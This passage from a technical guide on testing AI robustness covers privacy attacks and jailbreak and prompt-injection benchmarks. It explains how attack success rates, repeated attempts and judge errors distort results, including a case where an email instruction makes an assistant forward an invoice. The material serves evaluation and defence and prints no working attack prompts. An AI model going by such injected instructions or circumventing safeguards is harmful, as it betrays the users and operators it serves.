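How thorough these tests need to be depends on the data. The road-sign company's small cut-outs of signs contain little personal information, so a brief test and a written justification may be enough. A hospital that trains a model on patient records needs much stronger evidence.

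### Membership inference

In membership inference, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. To test for this, the assessor needs records from the training data (members) and similar records that were not in it (non-members). Simply flagging all records with a low loss as members often fails, because easy records have a low loss whether or not the model trained on them.

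A stronger attack compares each record with its own baseline. The tester trains several reference models, half with the record and half without it, and measures the record's loss in each. Suppose an unusual patient's record has a loss of about 0.2 in models that trained on it and about 3 in the others. If its loss in the hospital's model is 0.3, the record was probably in the training data. For a typical patient, the loss may be 0.2 in both groups, in which case the test cannot show whether the hospital's model trained on the record.

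Average accuracy is a poor measure of these attacks. The table compares two invented attacks on 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Members flagged | 6,000 | 200 |
| Non-members flagged | 4,000 | 1 |
| Average accuracy | 60% | 51% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 60% | 99.5% |

Attack B identifies 200 patients almost without error, even though its overall accuracy is hardly better than chance. Attack A cannot establish membership for anyone with much confidence. The difference is greater when members are rare. If only one candidate in 100 is a member, about 1.5% of the people A flags are members, compared with about two thirds of those B flags.

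An assessor should report the share of training records that a membership inference attack detects at a very low false-alarm rate, such as 0.1% or 0.01%, and include unusual records in the test. Measuring such low rates requires many records that were not used in training. With 10,000 of these, a rate of 0.01% means a single false alarm, so the estimate is very rough.

### Memorised text and differential privacy

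Generative models can reproduce parts of their training data word for word. In 2020 Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated large amounts of text with the language model GPT-2, selected 1,800 passages that looked memorised, and confirmed that 604 of them came from the training data. A developer can test for this more directly by giving the model the beginning of a training document and checking whether it continues with the original text. The developer should run the same test on documents that the model never saw, because a model can complete a famous quotation or a standard licence without having seen the particular document that contains it.

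Planted samples help here too. Before training, the developer adds a sentence such as "the access code is 482913", with six random digits. Afterwards it computes the loss for all million possible codes and ranks them from lowest to highest. The exposure of the planted code is

exposure = log₂(number of possible codes) − log₂(rank)

If the planted code ranks first, the exposure is about 20 bits, which suggests that the model has memorised it. A rank near the middle gives about one bit, the typical result for a code the model never saw. The developer can plant some codes once and others 10 or 100 times to see how repetition increases the risk. A low exposure does not rule out a leak, because real records may be easier to memorise than random digits.

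Differential privacy offers a guarantee in place of a test. It requires the training procedure to behave almost the same whether or not any one record is included. For two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible models,

P(training on *D* gives a model in *S*) ≤ e^*b* × P(training on *D*′ gives a model in *S*) + δ

Researchers usually write the privacy parameter *b* as ε, but it is unrelated to the perturbation budget. A smaller *b* means stronger protection. The parameter δ is a very small allowance for failure.

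Under this definition, the detection rate of a membership inference attack cannot exceed e^*b* times its false-alarm rate, plus δ. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, an attacker can detect at most about 0.27% of members if *b* = 1. If *b* = 8, the formula gives 298%, so it sets no limit. A supplier who claims differential privacy should therefore state both *b* and δ. The supplier should also say what counts as one record, because a guarantee for one photograph is much weaker than one for everything a person has contributed.

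The same definition gives some protection against poisoning, because it limits how much one altered record can change the probability of any result. With ten altered records, the factor rises from e^*b* to e^(10*b*), or about 22,000 if *b* = 1, so the protection quickly disappears.

To achieve differential privacy, developers usually limit how far each record can move the parameters in a training step and then add random noise. Both measures reduce accuracy. The loss is often largest for rare groups, because the model has few other examples of them to learn from. The hospital should therefore repeat its tests on rare cases after adding this protection, even if average accuracy has barely changed.

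## Testing language models and the agents built on them

The road-sign classifier chooses one of 40 answers, and each test photograph has one correct label. A large language model writes text piece by piece, and most requests have many good answers. An agent is a system in which a language model also takes actions, such as searching a mailbox or paying a bill. Testers still compare performance with and without a perturbation, but language models and agents lack several features that make classifiers easy to test.

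Two summaries of a contract can both be correct without sharing a sentence, so a program cannot score them by comparing them with one stored answer. Testers either limit themselves to tasks with results a program can check, such as multiple-choice questions and code that has to run, or have a person or another model judge each answer.

A change of wording also has no natural perturbation budget. A limit on the number of changed words would allow adding "not" to an instruction, which reverses its meaning, but forbid a paraphrase that keeps the meaning and shares hardly any words with the original. Testers therefore write several versions of each request and have people check that all of them have the same right answer, though the result then covers only those versions.

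Most developers of leading models disclose little about their training data, so an assessor can't tell which conditions the data cover or whether they include the test questions. The assessor has to define the domain of use from the product's purpose, for example by listing the languages and topics it should handle. Developers also often update models and the filters and hidden instructions around them, sometimes without changing the product name, so a result applies only to the version and settings that the tester recorded.

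### Rephrasing, reordering and formatting

Suppose an insurer tests its chatbot with 200 questions about its policies, each worded in ten ways. The chatbot gets 90% of the answers right, which is roughly the accuracy customers will experience. But it answers only 76% of the questions correctly in all ten wordings.

Rewording is only one cause of the other 24%. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. The insurer therefore also asks each question ten times in its original wording, and the chatbot answers 82% of them correctly all ten times. Without this control, a tester would have blamed rewording for all 24 points, when it accounts for only about six.

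Published measurements vary widely. In 2023 Sclar and colleagues found that the accuracy of Llama-2-13B differed by up to 76 percentage points when they changed only the layout of the examples and questions, such as spacing and separators. In 2024 Mirzadeh and colleagues found that adding an irrelevant statement to school mathematics problems lowered performance by up to 65%. Both tests used models now several generations old, so their results are poor evidence of how current models behave.

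Later work found smaller or more complicated effects. In 2025 Meincke and colleagues asked two OpenAI models 198 difficult science questions, 100 times in each wording. A polite or commanding tone changed the results considerably on some questions, but the differences largely cancelled out over the whole set. In the same year Hua and colleagues tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and traced much of the apparent sensitivity to the scoring. Programs that looked for an exact phrase had marked correct answers as wrong. When another language model judged the meaning instead, results varied much less between templates. An assessor should therefore read a sample of the answers marked wrong before concluding that a model is fragile.

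The order in which information arrives can matter more than its wording. Laban and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models the same tasks, either in one complete message or in pieces over a conversation. Performance was on average 39% lower when the tasks came in pieces. The insurer's customers will often explain their problem bit by bit, so a test that uses only complete questions would probably overstate how well the chatbot serves them.

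An agent has to be consistent as well as usually right. If it completes a task 90% of the time and its attempts are independent, it completes the task eight times in a row only 43% of the time. τ-bench (Yao and colleagues, 2024), which tests customer-service agents, reports the share of tasks that an agent completes in all of several attempts.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is a user's input that tries to get around a model's safety restrictions. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish et al., 2025) treats it as a type of prompt injection, which covers any instructions in the input meant to circumvent a system's limits. The paper follows the planned revision of ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard on AI terminology.

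CEN-CENELEC's draft on cybersecurity distinguishes two kinds of prompt injection by how the instructions reach the system. In direct prompt injection, attackers type the instructions into the system themselves. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions arrive in data such as a web page, and the victim is often the user. Both definitions refer to behaviour contrary to the system's intended use, so a tester has to write down the intended use before counting successful attacks. For example, if an assistant forwards an invoice because of an instruction in an e-mail, this may be either intended behaviour or a successful attack.

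A standard test needs a set of forbidden goals, a set of attacks, a judge that decides whether each goal was reached, and a rule for calculating the attack success rate. The rule is easy to overlook, but it can change the result substantially. Suppose testers try ten attacks on each of 100 goals, and exactly one attack works for 40 of the goals and none work for the rest. The success rate is 4% of attempts but 40% of goals.

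### Three benchmarks

MLCommons, an industry and research consortium that develops benchmarks, released a draft jailbreak benchmark, version 0.5, in October 2025. In the procedure Goel and colleagues describe, testers send a model 1,200 prompts from 12 hazard categories, such as privacy and violent crime, and a judge labels each answer as violating the rules or not. The testers then transform every prompt with every attack in the set and repeat the process. The "Resilience Gap" is the drop in the share of acceptable answers between the original prompts and the transformed ones.

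Attacks reduced the average share of acceptable answers from 79.9% to 60.1% across 39 models with downloadable parameters. Thirty-five of the models also got a lower grade. MLCommons published the results without naming the models, so a buyer cannot use the results to choose a product.

The benchmark averages the success rate over all attacks, whereas robust accuracy counts an input as safe only if every attack fails on it. Suppose one of 20 attacks always works and the other 19 never do. The average success rate is then 5%, but an attacker who knows which one works succeeds every time. Adding weak attacks to the set makes a model look safer. Goel and colleagues acknowledge this effect and say that the score is not an assessment of risk.

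Mazeika and colleagues released HarmBench in 2024 to compare attack methods as well as models. They used its 510 harmful behaviours to test 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. A trained classifier evaluates the models' answers.

AgentDojo (Debenedetti et al., 2024) tests agents against indirect prompt injection. An agent works through 97 tasks in simulated settings such as an e-mail account and a bank, and 629 test cases combine these tasks with an attacker's goals. A program checks the outcome, for example whether money has left the account, so scoring does not depend on anyone's interpretation of a text.

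AgentDojo also measures how many of the user's tasks the agent completes, with and without an attack. This matters because an agent that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. If a new filter lowers the insurer's attack success rate from 20% to 2% but also task completion from 85% to 60%, customers may find the safer agent useless. For chatbots, Scale AI's *Fortress* pairs each adversarial prompt with a harmless one on a related subject and reports how often the model wrongly refuses the harmless prompts.

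A benchmark's attacks can be much weaker than those of a determined attacker. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, wrote new attacks for the AgentDojo benchmark and tested them on an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The success rate rose from 11% for the strongest existing attack to 81% for the strongest new one. The model was the same, so treating the 11% as a property of the model would have greatly overstated its robustness.

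### Results from 2026

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) report testing four leading models in July 2026 for the research nonprofit FAR.AI. They combined known methods into 1,500 attacks, 1,000 at random and 500 chosen by experts. They used these attacks on forbidden requests in five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological or nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

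| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The cost limit for the last two models comes from FAR.AI's announcement, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). If none of 1,000 random attacks succeeds, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that at most about 0.3% of such attacks are universal. This limit does not cover attackers who adjust their attempts to a model's answers, because Timm and colleagues excluded such methods from the first version of the test. They describe it as a minimum standard that a model can meet without being secure.

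The most recent figures on indirect prompt injection come from a public tracker launched in December by Gray Swan (2026), a company that also tests models privately for AI developers. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Models with downloadable parameters generally did worse than closed ones. Part of that gap may come from filters that a company can run around a model it hosts, so a buyer who adds filters to a downloaded model should test the complete system.

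Gray Swan says it funds its public tests itself and controls the findings. It also developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia. Assessors should note this relationship, although Nvidia's model had the worst result on this test.

### From one attempt to a hundred

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

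1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p* = 1%, the probability that at least one of *k* = 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A supplier who reports that "99% of attacks fail" could therefore be describing a system that an attacker will probably defeat within 100 attempts.

Real attempts are rarely independent, and very different situations can produce the same average success rate. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success on one in ten of an attacker's goals and no chance on the rest. The average is 1% per attempt, but after 100 attempts on each goal the attacker has reached only about 10% of the goals, not the 63% expected if every goal had an independent 1% chance per attempt.

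Repeated attempts usually raise an attack's success rate, but by less than they would if each attempt were independent. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it reported results on a Gray Swan benchmark of strong prompt-injection attacks. The success rate was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after 100. If the attempts had been independent, it would have reached 38% after ten and 99% after 100. In the US AI Safety Institute's tests on AgentDojo, 25 attempts at each attack raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. Testers should therefore measure the rate at several numbers of attempts instead of calculating it from the single-attempt rate.

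People who repeat a result can easily leave out the number of attempts. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, a news report on the Gray Swan tracker, gives the 2.3% as an attack success rate without mentioning the 15 attacks. A reader could then compare it with another company's rate for a single attempt.

Attempts also differ in how much work they take. An automated script can send thousands of messages overnight, while an expert may spend a day on one conversation. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. But the expert time needed to defeat safeguards against biological misuse had risen from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. A pass-or-fail result would not have shown this improvement. Testers should report hours, queries, money and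 the attackers' skill alongside the success rate.

### When the judge is wrong

People cannot read hundreds of thousands of answers, so most jailbreak tests use a language model as the judge. The judge's errors matter most when few attacks succeed. Suppose attackers make 10,000 attempts and 100 of them succeed, a true rate of 1%. Suppose also that the judge correctly flags 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 2% of the failures.

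| | Flagged as a success | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Real failures | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The measured success rate is 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate, and more than two thirds of the flagged cases are false alarms. Even a perfect system would have a measured rate of 2%. At high rates, the same judge underestimates, giving 46% when the true rate is 50%.

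If the judge's detection rate *s* and false-alarm rate *f* are known, the tester can correct the result:

true rate = (reported rate − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*)

In the example, (0.0288 − 0.02) ÷ (0.90 − 0.02) gives 1%. The correction is very sensitive to *f*. With a false-alarm rate of 2.5% instead of 2%, the result would be about 0.4%. When successes are rare, having people read all 288 flagged answers is more reliable. They should also read a sample of the unflagged answers, although a sample of 1,000 would contain only about one of the ten missed successes.

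The judge in the MLCommons draft benchmark was much less accurate. Goel and colleagues tested it on 921 items with known labels, altered by all the attack techniques. It missed 17.1% of the violating answers and wrongly flagged 29.7% of the acceptable ones. If these rates also hold for the 39 models, the true share of violations under attack is only about 19%, compared with the measured 39.9%.

The correction cannot work for the unaltered prompts, because the measured share of violations there was 20.1%, lower than the judge's false-alarm rate alone would produce. The judge presumably raises fewer false alarms on ordinary answers than on answers to attacks. Part of the 19.8-point Resilience Gap may therefore come from the judge's errors. Goel and colleagues say that the judge's accuracy would not be acceptable in a final release but was stable enough for grading models relative to a reference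 system.

MLCommons had planned to release version 1.0 in early 2026, but in February it instead published a method, with a notice that it "is not a Benchmark release" (MLCommons, 2026). Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, explain that nobody had checked the judge's reliability separately for each family of attacks, so comparative results could mislead. The delay inconveniences buyers, but publishing a ranking before that check would have been worse.

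An assessor should ask for the judge's error rates on answers like those in the test, broken down by type of attack, language and hazard. Human readers also need a precise rule for what counts as a successful attack, because a model may agree to a forbidden request and then supply nothing useful. Testers who count such answers as successes will report a higher success rate than those who do not.

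### Can a public test set stay valid?

Once a test set is public, a developer can train a model on it, either deliberately or accidentally, by collecting web pages that contain the prompts. The model may then refuse the published prompts and still answer slightly different ones. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether this has happened, because the training data are undisclosed. Timm and colleagues adapted published attacks instead of copying them, because they expected developers to have blocked the widely circulated versions.

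It is legitimate to train a model on known attacks, because a developer should prepare it for conditions it will meet, and the improvement may extend to new attacks. A fixed set of public prompts can't show whether it does, but a tester can check by writing new prompts of the same kind and comparing the results. A model that resists 98% of the public prompts but only 80% of the new ones has probably learned the public set.

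The usual protection is to keep test material secret. MLCommons (2025) withholds both the 24,000 prompts and the judge of its safety benchmark AILuminate from the developers whose models it tests. Its draft jailbreak benchmark used public prompts with secret attacks, and MLCommons plans to use hidden prompts in version 1.0. Scale AI's *Fortress* publishes 500 of its 1,010 adversarial prompts and keeps the rest private, which would allow the comparison just described.

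Keeping test prompts secret makes it harder for outsiders to find faulty ones or check that the set is balanced. Testers also reveal the prompts to the developer when they send them to a model on the developer's servers, so even private sets need regular replacement. Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness*, a leaderboard based on a fixed set of 1,000 human-written prompts, has been marked as deprecated since January 2025.

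### Standard sets and expert red-teaming

The best argument for a standard set of attacks is that it allows comparison. If a company changes its attacks every quarter and they succeed less often, nobody can tell whether the model improved or the attacks got weaker. Maple and colleagues add that well-publicised kinds of jailbreak tend to dominate informal collections, and that a company using such a collection cannot justify its choice of attacks to an auditor. They propose classifying attacks by how they influence the model, with each prompt in exactly one category, and reporting results for each category. A fixed set is also cheap enough to run after every update.

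However, standard sets can miss attacks that skilled people find. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had people hold conversations with defended models on which automated, single-message attacks reportedly succeeded less than 10% of the time. The human attackers succeeded more than 70% of the time on HarmBench's goals. The models are old, but testing only single messages is still a problem. Cisco (2026), which sells security products for AI, found that the success rate in conversations ranged from 35 percentage points lower to 55 points higher than for single messages, depending on the model. Both the MLCommons draft and the method of Maple and colleagues focus on single messages.

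The results of expert red-teaming depend on who the experts are, how long they work and what they already know about the model. Two teams may report different findings on the same system, and a team that finds nothing may have stopped too early.

Timm and colleagues' experts found far more universal attacks than an automated random search did, but the success rates of the two methods ranked ten combinations of model and domain in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.93. An automated test may therefore be good enough to locate a weakness even when it greatly understates how easily an expert could exploit it. However, the result covers only two models, and both methods drew on the same collection of attack techniques. Experts free to use other techniques might have found different weaknesses.

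Testers should use red-teaming to find new failures, then add them to a standard set. Gray Swan designs its benchmarks this way, drawing on a community of more than 23,000 red-teamers. tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* describes a similar project from July 2026, in which organisers selected 4,216 tests from over 42,000 attempts in languages such as Swahili and Hausa. The project has not published any model scores, but it fills a gap because most standard sets are in English, and a model that refuses a request in English may answer it in another language.

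The insurer could run a standard set of tests after every update and hire outside experts before launch and after major changes. Its report should state the goals, the number of attempts, the attackers' effort, the judge's error rates and the share of useful tasks completed. The insurer also needs to rank the experts' findings by severity, since a jailbreak that produces a rude poem matters less than one that gets false claims paid.

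The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has proposed such a scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four ratings, each from zero to three. Two rate severity, based on how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do and how many kinds of task it works for. The other two rate how easy the jailbreak is to discover and to use. The draft is open for comment until 21 December 2026, and the Forum advises against relying on it before then.

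### Which standards cover generative models

No published international or European standard prescribes a complete robustness test for language models. The ISO/IEC 24029 series applies to them because they are neural networks, but the draft of Part 3 uses a fixed maximum perturbation, and a change of wording has no such maximum.

CEN-CENELEC's cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, comes closer. Its definitions cover the two kinds of prompt injection. They also cover attacks that extract a system's hidden instructions, which the draft classes as confidentiality attacks, and the poisoning of documents that a system retrieves while answering, which it classes as data poisoning. An insurer whose chatbot looks up policy documents would need to test for both, although the draft's testing clause has no heading for generative models.

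ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on managing AI within an organisation, requires procedures for assessing and treating risks but does not prescribe a jailbreak test. Goel and colleagues suggest that organisations use the standard to set their own maximum Resilience Gap for each hazard before releasing a product.

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those classed as posing systemic risk, to carry out and document adversarial testing, using standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. The article does not name any protocol or set a maximum attack success rate. It applies to the company that supplies the model, so an insurer that builds a chatbot on such a model cannot assume that the supplier's tests covered the insurer's documents, tools and customers.

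## Deciding, documenting and repeating the assessment

The road-sign company now has a result for each of its three claims and has to decide whether to release the new classifier. It uses three verdicts. A claim passes if the whole 95% interval meets the threshold and fails if the whole interval misses it. Otherwise the claim is undecided. (The company's figures, here and below, are invented.)

| Claim | Version tested | Threshold | Result | 95% interval | Verdict |
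|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Original classifier | Drop of at most 5 points and accuracy of at least 92%, at four visibilities | 4.5 points and 92.5%, at 200 metres only | 3.4 to 5.6 points; 91.3% to 93.7% | Undecided |
| Attacks | Hardened classifier | Robust accuracy of at least 50% at ε = 4/255 | 53.6% | 50.5% to 56.7% | Passed |
| Poisoning | Vote of 50 models | Certified accuracy of at least 60% against ten altered images | 66% | About 61% to 71% | Passed |

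Each result belongs to a different model and the company can install only one, so it can't count these results as two passes out of three. No version has passed more than one claim. The hardened classifier still needs its own fog test. It is 94% accurate on clear photographs, so it can lose only two points in fog before it falls below the required 92%. The voting system is too inaccurate to meet the fog claim.

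For a release decision, an undecided result has to count as not yet passed. Otherwise a developer could test on 100 photographs, get an interval so wide that it nearly always contains the threshold, and release almost any model.

### Why one score hides failures

Managers and buyers often want a single number. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) describes AURORA, which rates models from 0 to 100 with five labels, from "Not Robust" to "Very Robust". If the road-sign company averaged its results of 92.5%, 53.6% and 66%, it would get 71, which is in AURORA's "Robust" band. AURORA calculates its score differently, but in any average a good result offsets a bad one.

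*AI Agent Systems*, a survey, gives formulas for an average and for a stricter alternative. In *AI Agent Systems* (2026), *s* is 1 if the system completes task *i* under perturbation *m* and 0 if it does not:

average success = (1/*NM*) Σᵢ Σₘ *s*ᵢₘ

worst-case success = (1/*N*) Σᵢ minₘ *s*ᵢₘ

Suppose a tester runs a model on 100 tasks under ten perturbations, and the model fails each task under exactly one of them. Average success is 90%, but worst-case success is zero because every task fails once. Like robust accuracy, the worst-case figure suits tests against an attacker. AURORA also offers a version based on the most effective attack for each objective, which cannot exceed the average. But a worst-case figure doesn't show which perturbations caused the failures, so an engineer still needs the results for each perturbation.

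Those results can differ widely. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) tests agents that call other software. Their success rate was 93% when only the names of the tools changed, but 14% when evidence was missing from a tool's reply. Agents handled heavier versions of some disturbances better than milder ones, because an obvious breakdown is easier to recognise than an outdated or incomplete answer. A good result at the highest severity therefore doesn't guarantee good results below it, and the company was right to require a pass at each visibility.

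Choosing the weights in a combined score also involves judgement. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a benchmark for robot models that turn images and instructions into actions, weights every type of perturbation equally, but notes that a robot with frequent communication delays may need different priorities. It recommends reporting clean and perturbed results first, then each perturbation, then each severity. A combined score can still help track one product over time if the breakdown appears beside it.

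### Many tests and repeated tests

Suppose a product falls short on twenty properties, and each test independently has a 5% chance of passing it by mistake. The chance of at least one false pass is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

A supplier who advertises only the passes will therefore often have something to advertise, even if the product is deficient in every respect.

Requiring a product to pass all twenty tests before release largely removes this problem but makes the opposite error more likely. If a good product has a 10% chance of wrongly failing each test, it passes all twenty only 12% of the time. The developer will then be tempted to repeat the tests that went badly.

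Under the procedure that AESIA recommends, a developer who finds robustness insufficient changes the model, the experiments or the analysis, and repeats the cycle until the system reaches its goal. This is a sensible way to improve a model, but it makes the final assessment unreliable because each attempt gives a deficient model another chance to pass. If that chance is 5% each time, the model has a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts on fresh photographs. Reusing the same photographs is no better, because the developer gradually fits the model to them.

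The company should therefore keep its final test photographs unused until development ends, and record every attempt. In AESIA's employee-promotion example, the provider stores the experiments with each version of the model, which lets an assessor count them. If the company wants to advertise that it passed individual tests, it can divide the permitted 5% risk of a false pass by the number of tests. With twenty tests, each may have a 0.25% risk, and the risk of at least one false pass stays at or below 5% even if the tests are related. The company then needs about three times as many photographs to keep the same margin of error.

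The company should take similar care with the undecided fog test by setting the number of additional photographs in advance. If it adds them in small batches and stops at the first favourable result, each batch creates another chance of a false pass.

### What the report must contain

Another laboratory should be able to repeat the test from the report and the files supplied with it. For that it needs:

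- the exact model version, identified by a hash, with its numerical precision and any surrounding software, such as the rounding step;
- the claims and thresholds, with the date on which the company set them;
- the test data, their origin, how the company separated them from the training data, and every excluded item with the reason;
- the code, settings and random seeds, which are starting numbers that let a program repeat its "random" choices;
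- each perturbation budget, with its measure of size and the scale of the inputs;
- every attack tried, including those that failed, with the number of steps, restarts and queries and the hours spent;
- the access that the testers had, such as the parameters, the confidence scores or only the labels;
- all results with their intervals, including abandoned and repeated tests.

Excluding photographs from a test can change whether a classifier passes. The original classifier misread 150 of 2,000 photographs in fog. If the company removed 30 of these as "unreadable", accuracy would rise from 92.5% to 93.9%, with a lower limit of 92.9%, so the classifier would meet the 92% minimum. Some photographs may be unreadable, but someone who doesn't know the classifier's answers should decide which.

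The report should include failed attacks because they show how hard the testers tried. Publishing successful attacks in full could help real attackers, so the company can put the working sticker patterns in a confidential annex for the assessor.

EU law requires some of this for high-risk systems. Under Annex IV of the AI Act, their technical documentation must include the testing procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, the metrics for robustness, and test logs and reports dated and signed by the responsible people. The Act does not apply directly to a display in a car, but the road-sign company can still use Annex IV. The annex does not explicitly require seeds or failed attacks, so a provider could satisfy its wording with a report that nobody can reproduce.

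CEN-CENELEC's prEN 18282 has a separate clause on documentation, with headings for the system's circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats and risks, the measures and tests, and the instructions for use. This order lets a reader trace each test back to the threat that prompted it. The acceptance criteria take up less than a page, which is too short to include thresholds suited to each kind of product. According to the introduction, the draft offers no guarantee against all possible attacks, so a report based on it should call a product "secure" only if it names the attacks in question.

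AESIA says the documentation should also inform the organisation that will use the system. It should give the permitted ranges of inputs and settings, the minimum values that the provider guarantees, and what happens when the system cannot meet them, such as an alert to an operator or a shutdown. It should also disclose known conflicts, for example between robustness and privacy.

### Who may assess

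CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), the draft behind EN 18286, distinguishes internal (first-party) audits from external (second- or third-party) audits. The second party is typically a customer, and the third party is independent of both the company and the customer. An outside firm may conduct an internal audit on the company's behalf, so an assessment by an external laboratory isn't necessarily independent.

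A notified body is an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products under EU law. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, providers of most systems listed in Annex III, such as recruitment software, assess their own compliance without one. Biometric systems need a notified body unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's specifications. Products under Annex I follow the assessment procedure in their own legislation.

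Independence mainly affects the choice of tests and the decision to stop testing, where developers tend to be too lenient with their own products. An independent assessor may still lack access or skill. An outside laboratory that can only query the classifier may find fewer weaknesses than the company's engineers, who have its parameters. A laboratory that depends on the company for future work may also hesitate to fail its classifier.

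The company can reduce these problems by dividing the work with the laboratory. The company sets the thresholds and hands over the parameters, while the laboratory chooses the attacks and keeps the test photographs. The contract should set a fee that doesn't depend on the result and allow the laboratory to publish every verdict. For security, the laboratory can also use ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), a European standard that sets baseline requirements. A companion document, TS 104 216, gives guidance on checking whether a system meets them.

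### When to test again

A result describes one version of a model under the conditions and attacks known at the time. The table lists events that should lead to new tests.

| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retraining or fine-tuning | All tests, including those for poisoning and leaks |
| Continued learning in use | All tests at set intervals, on old and new data |
| Compression, a new processor or new software libraries | Disturbances, attacks and proofs, on the converted model |
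| A new region, camera or group of users | Data coverage, detection of unfamiliar inputs, disturbances |
| A newly published attack | Attack tests, on the unchanged model |
| An incident or a monitoring alarm | Tests of the suspected condition, on new data |

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), the draft on statistical methods, requires models that keep learning to be tested on both the old and the updated data. Suppose the country introduces a new design for some signs, which soon make up 10% of those on the road. After an update, the classifier's accuracy on the new signs rises from 60% to 95%, but its accuracy on the old ones falls from 97% to 93%. Overall accuracy barely changes, from 93.3% to 93.2%, even though the error rate on the old signs more than doubles.

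Newly published attacks matter even if the model hasn't changed. The hardened classifier passed so narrowly that it would fail if a better attack caused errors on six more photographs. The company should run new attacks that break models or defences similar to its own, but it doesn't have to respond to every research paper.

The important legal term is "substantial modification". CEN-CENELEC, adapting the AI Act's definition, defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A provider often cannot tell whether an update affects compliance until it has tested the new version, so it should run at least a short set of tests after every update.

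### Monitoring for drift

Conditions can also change gradually while the system is in use, which engineers call drift. AESIA distinguishes a change in the inputs from a change in the correct answers to the same inputs. If cars meet more fog than expected, the inputs have changed. If the government lowers the speed limit in towns from 50 to 30, the sign at the edge of a town looks the same, but the display should now show 30.

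The company can detect the first kind without labels, for instance by tracking how often the display goes blank. To detect the second kind, it needs correct answers from a source other than the classifier. AESIA suggests estimating accuracy from the model's confidence when labels are missing, but this method is least reliable when inputs or laws change, which is when the company most needs it. A classifier can stay confident on unfamiliar inputs, and its confidence does not account for changes in the law. In another AESIA example, police officers correct the system's mistakes. Their corrections are useful for retraining, but they cover only errors that someone noticed, so they do not give a reliable error rate.

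A regular random sample works better. Suppose the company labels 500 photographs a month and investigates if it finds 24 or more errors. At the expected accuracy of 97%, it would find about 15 errors a month and have a false alarm in slightly less than one month in 50. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about one in five. If accuracy fell to 95%, the company would detect this in about 60% of months, so a small decline may go unnoticed for a while. ISO/IEC require such checks to use the original thresholds and to be more frequent where the risk is higher.

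### Should certificates expire?

Hamon and colleagues raised this question about systems that keep learning, and Article 44 of the AI Act is a partial answer. Certificates from notified bodies last at most five years for systems under Annex I and four years for those under Annex III, and the body can extend them after reassessing the system. Providers that assess their own systems don't receive such a certificate, so these time limits don't apply to them.

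An expiry date alone is a crude limit, because a model may change the day after certification and attack methods can improve a lot in four years. But if a certificate lapsed after every change, providers might delay security updates to keep it. The Act allows a compromise for systems that keep learning, since changes the provider specified in the first assessment do not count as substantial. A good certificate would name the model version and the permitted changes, require specified tests after each change, and still expire on a fixed date.

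Buyers should also check what a "certificate" covers. AESIA's section on certification mentions the Hippocratic License and RAIL, a family of "responsible AI" licences. These licences restrict how people may use a model or software, but they are not evidence that anyone has tested its robustness.

### When a test fails

The developer can narrow the domain of use, hand the task to a person, retrain the model or decide not to release it. Narrowing the domain is the quickest option. If the classifier failed only at a visibility of 100 metres, the company could exclude fog that thick, provided the car can detect it and turn the display off. But a limit chosen from a failed test is fitted to that test, so the company has to confirm it on new photographs.

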